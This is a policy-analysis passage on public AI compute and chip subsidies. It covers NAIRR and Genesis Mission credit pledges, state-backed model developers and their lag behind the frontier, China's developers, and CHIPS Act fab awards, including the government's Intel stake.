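The AI Now Institute argues that NAIRR could worsen the concentration it is supposed to reduce. The government task force that designed the full programme wanted to spend $2.25 billion of its $2.6 billion total on contracts with cloud companies. It proposed six-year contracts with at least six providers at a time and a limit of $200 million for each. The institute calls this a subsidy to an already concentrated market and concludes that it would entrench the incumbents despite the limit. An existing NSF service offers only four commercial clouds, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM.

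Davies and Vipra make a similar argument about public compute in general. They call the problem "value capture", meaning that the public pays while private companies keep most of the benefit. Cloud companies can capture value through rental fees, and AI companies by training models on public machines and keeping the profits. The problem remains when governments build their own machines, because most of the money for hardware goes to dominant chip suppliers. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Solstice all use Nvidia chips. Davies and Vipra's interviewees added that a government that insists on AI hardware has fewer suppliers to choose from and so less bargaining power.

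The criticism that NAIRR enriches large cloud providers is weak. A provider could get at most about $33 million a year from it, while Amazon's cloud business alone had sales of more than $100 billion in 2024. A stronger criticism is that it could make researchers dependent on one provider, since those who learn a company's tools and write their software for its chips will find it hard to switch. Donors can also influence the research itself, as in the NAIRR pilot, where some companies could reserve their credits for particular types of institution or work.

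### The Genesis Mission pledges

In October 2026, eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and laboratories take part in the programme. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, $100 million each from AMP and Emerald AI, and $50 million each from Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron.

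Nvidia accounts for 42% of the total, and the three chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Micron together account for 65%. Another 23% comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Companies that a public alternative might compete with are therefore paying for a large part of it.

Here the companies are the donors, so the complaint that public compute sends taxpayers' money to incumbents does not directly apply. But their gifts may cost them much less than the headline amounts. If a cloud company charges $2.50 for a chip-hour that costs it $1 to supply, $50 million of credits costs it $20 million, and less still if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. In return, it gets thousands of scientists who know its products. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that part of Nvidia's money will back cloud providers that serve the government. These providers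 may well buy its chips. Nvidia has not said how it will divide the money among them, university research and quantum computing.

The government also has less control over credits than it would over its own machine. The donors sell the same chip time to paying customers, and it is unclear how they will set any aside for scientists (Constantin, 2026, *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*). If demand rises, a researcher with credits may have to wait behind a company with a contract. When the credits run out, the researcher will have to pay the normal price or rewrite the software for another system.

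Some public funding also requires company participation. Large teams that applied to a $293 million Genesis funding call had to include an industry partner (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories. But the rule does not by itself favour incumbents, because small companies can also be partners.

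Even if the donors supplied all $2.4 billion as compute at $2.50 per chip-hour, it would pay for only about 22,000 H100s running continuously for five years. At its expected 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in two and a half weeks. The actual amount of compute is smaller because the $2.4 billion also includes AI tools and Nvidia's quantum funding. Access to a finished model can help a chemist a great deal, but it does not enable a new developer to train a competing one.

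The October pledges followed others in July, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners. The two totals may overlap. Microsoft separately offered $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, calls this "a mere drop in the bucket" and assumes Microsoft wants a leading place in the programme.

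The pledges therefore support the critics' argument about dependence, though there is no evidence yet that they have strengthened any incumbent. They give scientists useful resources that Congress has not paid for, but do little to create a counterweight to the donors, who decide what to offer and whether to renew it.

### The case for publicly owned machines

Supporters of public ownership accept much of this criticism and conclude that governments should stop relying on rented and donated compute. New York took this approach with Empire AI, a group of universities that shares a computing centre. The state committed $275 million and private donors $125 million, and the aim was to own the infrastructure instead of licensing it from a cloud company.

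A government that owns computers can reserve time on them for work that no company wants to pay for, keep prices stable during a shortage and refuse access to incumbents. It could also give an entrant most of a machine for several months, which small donations of computing credits cannot provide. Several European developers have already trained models on public machines.

Owning computers replaces dependence on a cloud company with dependence on a chipmaker, but the owner can reduce that too. The US Energy Department built its Frontier supercomputer with AMD chips, and its emphasis on portable software has helped users move smoothly between several generations of hardware. Britain plans to buy from a range of suppliers and reserve part of its AI Research Resource for new types of chip. A small chipmaker might gain more from one such customer than from a grant, because it could then show other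 buyers that its product works. But using many kinds of chip makes a system harder to run, and AI developers usually prefer the software they already know.

Publicly owned machines also need political support for longer than most governments stay in office. Britain paused an investment of about £900 million in a new supercomputer in 2024, then promised up to £750 million for one in Edinburgh the following year. Researchers who had planned around the first machine lost time. The government could have cancelled a cloud contract in the same budget decision, but that would have wasted less preparation.

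None of this removes the limit that size imposes. Davies and Vipra say that public compute cannot fix concentration on its own. They recommend combining it with competition rules, such as limits on cloud companies that compete with their customers, and fair access to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which much AI research depends.

### Why research access can be worth paying for anyway

The argument for giving scientists compute applies even if none of them reaches the frontier. Nagar and Eaves base it on public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. A published method for designing drugs is an example. The university that discovers it gets only a small part of the benefit, so it cannot earn enough from such discoveries to pay for the compute they require. Governments already fund laboratories and telescopes for the same reason.

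Scientists also need a fixed amount of compute, regardless of how much frontier developers have. Renting 16 H100s for a month-long experiment would cost about $29,000, and 5,000 H100s in constant use could support about 3,750 such experiments a year. Most of the researchers and startups that Davies and Vipra heard about needed small clusters like this. Nagar and Eaves still consider NAIRR too small for the American research community, even without counting companies.

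Publicly funded computing power can also help outsiders check the incumbents' work. Academics who cannot run large models must rely on what the developers tell them, and many leave for companies that have the chips. If more of them could test models and study safety at universities, outsiders would have better evidence about the technology, even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same. Britain's guarantee of compute for its AI Security Institute serves this purpose.

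The AI Now Institute objects that supporters too readily assume that more AI research benefits the public. It argues that bringing in more researchers will not challenge companies' dominance if those companies keep setting the direction of the field. Published research may even help the incumbents most, because they have the chips to apply a new method at the largest scale. That is a good reason not to count research access as a measure against concentration, but a new drug developed with public compute would be no less valuable. Whether the compute is worth its cost depends on what scientists would have achieved by spending the same money on staff, data or laboratory equipment, which NSF's count of 800 projects does not measure.

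## How close state-backed developers have come to the frontier

Cheaper compute and public money can add frontier developers only if the companies they help reach the frontier and stay there. Several governments have supported model developers for long enough to test this. Most of these developers publish open-weight models, so a useful measure is the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. An entrant whose models trail the best open-weight ones adds little capability to what anyone can already download for free, though its models may offer other advantages, such as better support for a national language.

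### How far open-weight models trail

To calculate the lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finds the day on which a closed model first did as well:

lag = today's date − date on which a closed model first reached the same score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by then the best closed model scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

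Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier grows by one day every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gave four months. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI's definition of catching up is more lenient than Raschka's. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates its capability index many times from random samples of the results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the average gap six months. The gap may therefore have narrowed by more than the drop from four months to three suggests, although the two calculations use different tests and one covers only a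 single day.

Trends on a single index can also mislead. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed in June that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking steadily and, extended in a straight line, would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka found a lag of 93 days for that same date. Dborin doubted the straight-line forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

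The lag is longer on some tasks. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Practice on public tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI also suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and notes that closed developers do not always release their best models. Both would make the true gap larger than the published lag.

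Government testers disagree on which tasks have the longest lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025 but level with one from February 2026 on cybersecurity, so its cyber lag was shorter than its overall lag.

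Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts open models' lag behind closed ones into a difference in ability, measured by the longest software tasks that models complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. Either kind is adequate for a two-hour task. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

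### Five developers with public support

The five developers below received very different kinds of help. The training compute figures (C) come from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, using the sizes the developers published. Several of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights on each token, and for these N counts only the active weights. The last column gives an open-weight model with roughly similar results in the developer's tests, which probably favour the developer's own model.

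| Model and release | Main public support | Operations in pretraining | Comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland), September 2025 | Time on a public supercomputer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 |
| Olmo 3 32B (US), November 2025 | Federal research grant | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Qwen3 32B, April 2025 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France), December 2025 | State investment and some public compute | Not published | Kimi K2, July 2025 |
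| K-EXAONE (South Korea), around New Year 2026 | National contest for chips and data | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 |
| Sarvam 105B (India), early 2026 | Subsidised chips | about 0.7 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |

Apertus is the purest example of public development. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, whose Alps machine has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger model took about six million chip-hours to train, which would cost $15 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year old when Apertus was released and had never been the best model available.

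Lack of compute for pretraining does not explain that result. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than five months after Apertus, was close to the frontier, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Apertus. Moonshot used a mixture of experts, which gets more out of each operation, and put far more work into the later stages of training. The Swiss team also accepted limits that most companies do not. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the team respected website owners' requests not to use their text, removed personal information and published all its training data and code.

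Version 1.5 of the Swiss model Apertus can also process images and audio and is better at using software tools, Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5* reported in July 2026. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counts more than four million downloads and some real-world uses but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Its makers compare it with open models of the same size, a reasonable standard for public research but a much lower one than the frontier. Thomas Schulthess, the supercomputing centre's director, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

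South Korea has set its developers the more ambitious target of reaching at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) on chips, data and staff for them, and to eliminate teams at regular reviews. LG's K-EXAONE came out ahead in the first review, in January 2026.

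Whether a model meets the 95% target depends on which foreign model officials compare it with. LG calculated that K-EXAONE reached 104% of the average score of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher than Qwen3-235B in April 2025. If LG's comparison is right, K-EXAONE was at least eight months behind the best closed models when it came out.

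The Korean contest also made catching up harder by requiring teams to train their models from scratch. The government eliminated Naver partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba. The rule makes sense if the aim is independence from foreign technology, but an entrant that wants to reach the frontier quickly would normally build on the best free models available.

India's largest compute allocation gave the startup Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100s for six months. Renting them at $2.50 per GPU-hour would have cost about $45 million. By Sarvam's own tests, its 105-billion-parameter model roughly matched gpt-oss-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. That is a good result for a company of its size, and Sarvam's models are especially strong in Indian languages. But o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, so Sarvam was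 at least 14 months behind the frontier.

In Europe, Mistral had less public help but more success. Besides the investment from the French state bank, it used some computing time on Leonardo, an EU-supported supercomputer in Italy, for its first model in 2023. Private investors funded most of its later growth, putting in €1.7 billion in one round in September 2025. Mistral compared its Large 3 model with Kimi K2, which also scores below o1 on Epoch AI's index. By that comparison, Mistral was about a year behind the closed frontier, roughly as far as in April 2024, when its Mixtral 8x22B scored below the version of GPT-4 released 13 months earlier.

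An older European project shows how quickly a single allocation of public compute loses its value. In 2022, volunteers from around the world trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, using slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which was by then two years old. The project ended without a larger successor, and later models soon made BLOOM obsolete.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is partly publicly funded. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it and paid for most of its early work. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, about half from NSF, to build open models for science. Its Olmo 3 model, trained on about a sixth as many tokens, came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which was released seven months earlier. Ai2 also publishes its data and code, so other researchers can trace a behaviour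 of Olmo back to the text that may have caused it. By contrast, Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open-weight releases came with full information about the training data.

All five developers were further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models, which trail it by three to four months. The frontier has also moved a long way since these releases. The top score on Epoch AI's index was about 154 when K-EXAONE appeared, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. In an October lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed the most important open-weight models by date. Mistral appears twice in 2023, but every entry from 2025 and 2026 is from OpenAI or a Chinese company. The list leaves out Olmo, although Lambert worked on it.

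### China's many near-frontier developers

China is the main example that suggests state support can work. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all repeatedly released models within months of the frontier. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November.

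Chinese AI developers work with far fewer chips than their American competitors. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese chipmakers have replaced only part of the missing supply. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Public support is one of five common explanations for China's success, along with large private firms, efficient training, copying from American models and open publication. All five may be partly true, but they have different implications for a government that wants to repeat that success.

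Chinese governments at every level invest in AI, and Z.ai has taken money from state funds in several cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu. DeepSeek built R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund. Moonshot's best-known backers are Alibaba and Tencent, both private companies, and its models have recently been closer to the frontier than Z.ai's. Developers therefore did not need direct state investment to get near the frontier, and there is no obvious link between state money and performance among these few companies.

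The cities' compute vouchers look too small to explain much of the developers' progress. Qian and colleagues cite a 2024 source saying that Beijing committed 100 million yuan a year, and they note similar programmes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu. Beijing's sum is about $14 million, which would buy 5.6 million chip-hours at $2.50 each. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A year of Beijing's vouchers could therefore pay for two such training runs, but the city has many more than two AI companies, and the final run is only a small part of a model's cost. The vouchers may matter more to small firms that adapt existing models.

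Large private firms are a better explanation for the scale of Chinese AI than Beijing's vouchers. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than a thousand times as much per year as the vouchers. It trains its own models, rents chips to others and owns part of Moonshot, much like the American partnerships between cloud companies and developers. But DeepSeek had no such partner when it built R1. A large budget is not enough either, since Amazon's Ergo is still three months behind Moonshot's Kimi even though Amazon has far more compute.

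**Efficient training.** Epoch AI's data support the view that Chinese developers get a lot from little compute:

| Model | Release | Operations in training | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 500 × 10²⁴ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150.0 |
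| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later, using about 1/86 of the compute. Algorithmic progress usually cuts the compute needed two- to sixfold a year, so six months should cut it by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.4. Either xAI used its chips very inefficiently, or Moonshot had help that the compute figures leave out. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference.

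The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is fairer because OpenAI used almost the same amount of compute for it as Alibaba did for Qwen3-235B. Alibaba's model scored five points higher, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The Chinese developers are therefore probably good at training efficiently, but they may not be the only ones. American companies have less reason to save compute on their largest models.

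Much of the recent progress has also come from the later stages of training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from further training. A developer with a good base model can therefore improve it without paying for another pretraining run.

In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves it from finding the right answers by trial and error or paying experts to write them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models.

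Even 16 million exchanges are a small amount of text for training a model. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15 trillion the Swiss used to train Apertus. But answers from a frontier model are much more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially in the later stages of training. The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved any model, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

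Distillation would help explain why open-weight models do worse on private tests, because a copied model may be weak on topics its training questions did not cover. It explains R1 less well. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, the model R1 was meant to match, so DeepSeek could not simply copy that reasoning. DeepSeek also published its own method for training on problems with checkable solutions.

Chinese developers publish their weights and often describe their methods in detail, so each can start from the others' work. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's V3, and Z.ai used another DeepSeek technique in GLM-5 to process long texts with less computation. This helps explain why China has many developers near the frontier instead of one leader far ahead of the rest.

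But developers in Switzerland, India and South Korea could read the same papers on DeepSeek's methods and did not get as close to the frontier. Published research seems to help most when a developer also has many experienced engineers and enough chips to apply it quickly. China has many such engineers, partly because the state has funded universities for decades, which is a much slower form of support than compute vouchers.

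A foreign government could adopt open publication and efficient methods fairly cheaply, but it could not easily create a company like Alibaba. If distillation explains much of the Chinese success, subsidised entrants can follow the frontier closely only while the leaders let outsiders use their best models.

### What would have happened without the support

Nobody can directly measure a subsidy's effect, because nobody can observe what the developer would have achieved without the money. As with startup grants, officials may have picked a company that was going to do well anyway.

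The evidence that government support made a difference is strongest for the developers farthest from the frontier. Apertus would almost certainly not exist without Switzerland's public universities and supercomputer, because no company was going to pay for a model with those restrictions. Sarvam raised about $41 million from investors in 2023, slightly less than the market price of the chips that India arranged for it, so it could hardly have trained the same models on its own.

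The state-backed developers that came closest also had other sources of money. LG had been building models since 2021 and released one the month before the Korean government chose its team. It can also afford to continue without public help, so the public chips may partly have replaced chips it would have bought itself. Ai2 released Olmo 3 only three months after NSF announced its grant, so most of the work must have come earlier. The fair test of the grant will be the models Ai2 trains over the next few years.

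In China, the timing of state investment makes its effect even harder to isolate. State funds from Hangzhou and other cities invested in Z.ai in 2025, when it was already one of the country's leading developers. A comparison of Chinese companies with and without state investors could therefore find better models at the state-backed ones even if the money had no effect. DeepSeek got close to the frontier without a state shareholder, but like other Chinese developers it benefited from public universities and a reliable electricity supply, so its success doesn't show that it could have done so without the state.

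Support for one developer can also harm another. If a subsidised company hires engineers from an unsubsidised competitor, or uses chips the competitor would have rented, the country may end up with the same number of strong developers as before. Looking only at the subsidised company would then exaggerate the effect of the support. It is also possible to underestimate the effect when a model is disappointing, since Sarvam may be far behind the frontier and still be much better than it would have been without subsidised chips.

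Howell's cut-off study of energy startups had thousands of applicants, which helped it separate the effect of a grant from officials' choice of winners. National model programmes usually support a handful of companies, chosen because they differ from the rest. South Korea's contest comes closest to a usable comparison, because the government supported five teams from the same date and then dropped two, Naver and NC AI. If the remaining teams outperform those two over the next few years, continued support is one possible reason. But officials dropped the two after seeing their models, and Naver has its own cloud business to fall back on, so even a clear difference would be weak evidence that the support helped.

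## Subsidies for chip factories and what they have produced

Switzerland and India gave their developers time on Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes mainly in Taiwan. Fab subsidies target manufacturing, an earlier stage of the supply chain. They cost far more than public compute and take years to have an effect. For AI, the main question is whether a new fab leads to more AI chips.

### How governments pay for a fab

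A modern fab costs more than $20 billion to build, according to a Bloomberg report that Brown cites in the trade publication Electronics360. Governments can cover part of this cost with the same grants, loans and share purchases they offer startups, or with a tax credit, which refunds a fixed share of what the company spends on buildings and equipment. The US government normally pays fab grants in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones.

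The federal tax credit is usually worth more than the grants, which get most of the attention. On a $20 billion American fab, a 10% grant is worth $2 billion, while the credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, is worth $7 billion if all the spending qualifies. A $5 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate saves the company $100 million a year. The credit is available only for fabs whose construction begins before 31 December 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, 2026). TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December.

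After a chip factory is built, it still has to be equipped and tested before volume production can begin. TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. In Taiwan, getting from groundbreaking to production typically takes about two years, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) notes that once the machines are in place, testing the production lines and increasing output can take up to another year. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production until the second half of 2027.

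A new fab also wastes many chips at first. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and it largely determines what each one costs:

cost per working chip = W ÷ (n × y)

Here W is the cost of processing a wafer, n the number of chips on it and y the yield. If a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 large AI processors, each working processor costs $600 at a 50% yield and $400 at 75%. Engineers raise the yield by finding and removing the causes of defects, which requires making many wafers.

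### Why private companies may build too few fabs

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, measured how quickly chipmakers' costs fall with experience. They used 17,089 survey responses from companies that ordered wafers from foundries between 2004 and 2019. In the model, the cost of a wafer depends on the foundry's accumulated experience H:

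cost = c₁ × H^(−0.36)

H = 1 + A + 0.18 × B + 0.14 × C

A is the foundry's past output of the same generation of chip, B is its past output of other generations, and C is other countries' past output of the same generation. Doubling H cuts the cost by about 22%, because 2^(−0.36) ≈ 0.78.

A foundry therefore learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign competitor's. But foreign wafers are so numerous that they can matter more in total, especially to a newcomer. Suppose the leader has made 700,000 wafers of one generation and the rest of the world 300,000. In thousands, H is 743 for the leader and 141 for a newcomer. The newcomer's costs start about 80% above the leader's, a large handicap but much smaller than if it had to learn everything for itself.

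The knowledge probably travels through shared customers and suppliers. For example, when TSMC and ASML improve a production step together, ASML can then apply what it learned at other foundries. Goldberg and colleagues could not observe this directly. They inferred it from prices in countries that adopted a technology late, which started lower than the first producers' prices had. When they left cross-border learning out of the model, the estimated cost reduction per doubling fell from 22% to 12%, and when they also left out learning between generations, it fell to 4.5%. They could not rule out early subsidies in the late-adopting countries as another explanation for the price pattern. Their data also stop before today's most advanced processes.

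Learning by doing does not by itself justify a subsidy, because a company that expects production to lower its own future costs already has a reason to produce more now, even at a lower profit. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries would have charged about 9% more if they had ignored the value of future learning.

A company has no financial reason to count the savings it creates for others. Suppose a new fab would lose its owner $1 billion over its lifetime but save other manufacturers $3 billion. The owner won't build it, although the industry as a whole would gain $2 billion. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 billion would change the decision. But if foreign companies receive $2.5 billion of the savings, the country that pays the subsidy spends just over $1 billion to save its own manufacturers $500 million.

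The other reason companies may build too little, or in the wrong place, is the risk of disruption. Companies learn by producing, which gives the largest producers an advantage, so production tends to gather in a few companies and countries. If production there stops, carmakers, hospitals and armies all lose, but the foundry has no reason to consider their losses when it chooses a site. Goldberg and colleagues consider this a valid reason for subsidies even where companies capture all the benefits of their own learning.

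### The four largest CHIPS Act awards

The CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion for American chip factories. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies. About 59% of the grant money was for leading-edge processors and 20% was for advanced memory. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award by June 2026.

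| Company | Award | Original plan | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $6.6 billion grant, up to $5 billion in loans | Arizona: 4 nm chips from 2024, 3 nm from 2026, 2 nm by 2030 | 4 nm in production since late 2024, 3 nm due in the second half of 2027, 2 nm still due by 2030 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion grant, partly converted into shares | New leading-edge fabs in Arizona and Ohio, with Ohio opening in 2026 | Arizona fab open since late 2025, Ohio delayed to 2030 |
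| Micron | $6.4 billion grant | Memory fabs in Idaho and New York, with New York opening in 2028 | New York delayed to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion grant | Texas fab from 2024 | 2 nm trial runs planned for December, commercial production for 2027 |

"Nm" stands for nanometres, but the numbers are now names for generations of technology rather than measurements. Chips with lower numbers are denser and more efficient.

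TSMC has made the most progress. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, though the city has an interest in the project's reputation. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey data from 2005 to 2008, buyers reported yields above 75% on 89% of Taiwanese orders but only 78% of American ones. The Arizona fab could draw on TSMC's existing experience, so it did not start at the beginning of the learning curve.

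Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, reports that Samsung was still installing and testing equipment at the fab in November. The company has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that the fab's yields will determine whether such orders lead to a wider recovery in Samsung's foundry business.

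The subsidy programme caused some of the delays. Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, an American maker of older chips, pushed back projects while they waited for money, and the first final award came more than two years after the Act passed. TSMC also lacked workers who could install the equipment. Intel blamed weak demand for the Ohio delay and said in 2025 that it might cancel the fab if it could not find more customers. Micron needed an environmental review because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland.

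TSMC's later expansion shows how hard it is to tell what the grants achieved. The company raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. Its grant stayed the same, so it fell from 10% of the planned investment to 2.5%. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC's chairman, in the same release, credits demand from American customers. TSMC also brought forward production at its second fab from 2028 to 2027, which one of its executives attributed to demand for AI. TSMC may spend $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, and the whole grant would cover about five and a half weeks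 of that spending.

Tariffs may have mattered too. President Trump has argued that they work better than grants, and in March 2025 he asked Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act. Since then the grant, the tax credit, the threat of tariffs and the AI boom have all given TSMC reasons to build in Arizona, and nobody has separated the grant's effect from the others.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company. It paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had received another $2.2 billion earlier, for a total of $11.1 billion.

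In the deal, the government gave up some control over how Intel uses the money. It released Intel from the construction milestones in its original grant, according to the Congressional Research Service. Intel also announced that the government would drop its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. The government has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters. Its main protection is an option to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business. Using the option would dilute the other shareholders, and Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage a sale.

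According to court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, Intel's board minutes described the proposed terms of the deal as unattractive. A Commerce Department lawyer warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict, and advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate payment. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

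So far the government has made a large paper profit on its Intel shares. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued them at about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is well over twice the total Intel is to receive. But a higher share price doesn't show that the money led to more fabs. Intel can now spend the former grant money on other things, and the Ohio fab remains four years behind schedule.

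The government's stake in Intel gives officials a reason to favour the company over TSMC and Samsung, whose American fabs they also subsidise. Government stakes in AI companies raise the same concern. Pushing chip designers towards Intel could reduce dependence on TSMC, but the designers may end up with worse or more expensive chips.

### America's share of advanced chips

The United States had 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022. These figures cover all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and household appliances. Industry and government estimates usually put the American share of capacity for leading-edge processors in 2022 at about zero.

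One estimate of what has changed comes from Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They estimate that TSMC's first Arizona fab accounts for 2.3% of the advanced wafers that the world will make in 2026. They assume that the fab makes 24,000 wafers a month but don't show how they calculated the world total. Their percentage implies

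24,000 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 1.04 million wafers a month

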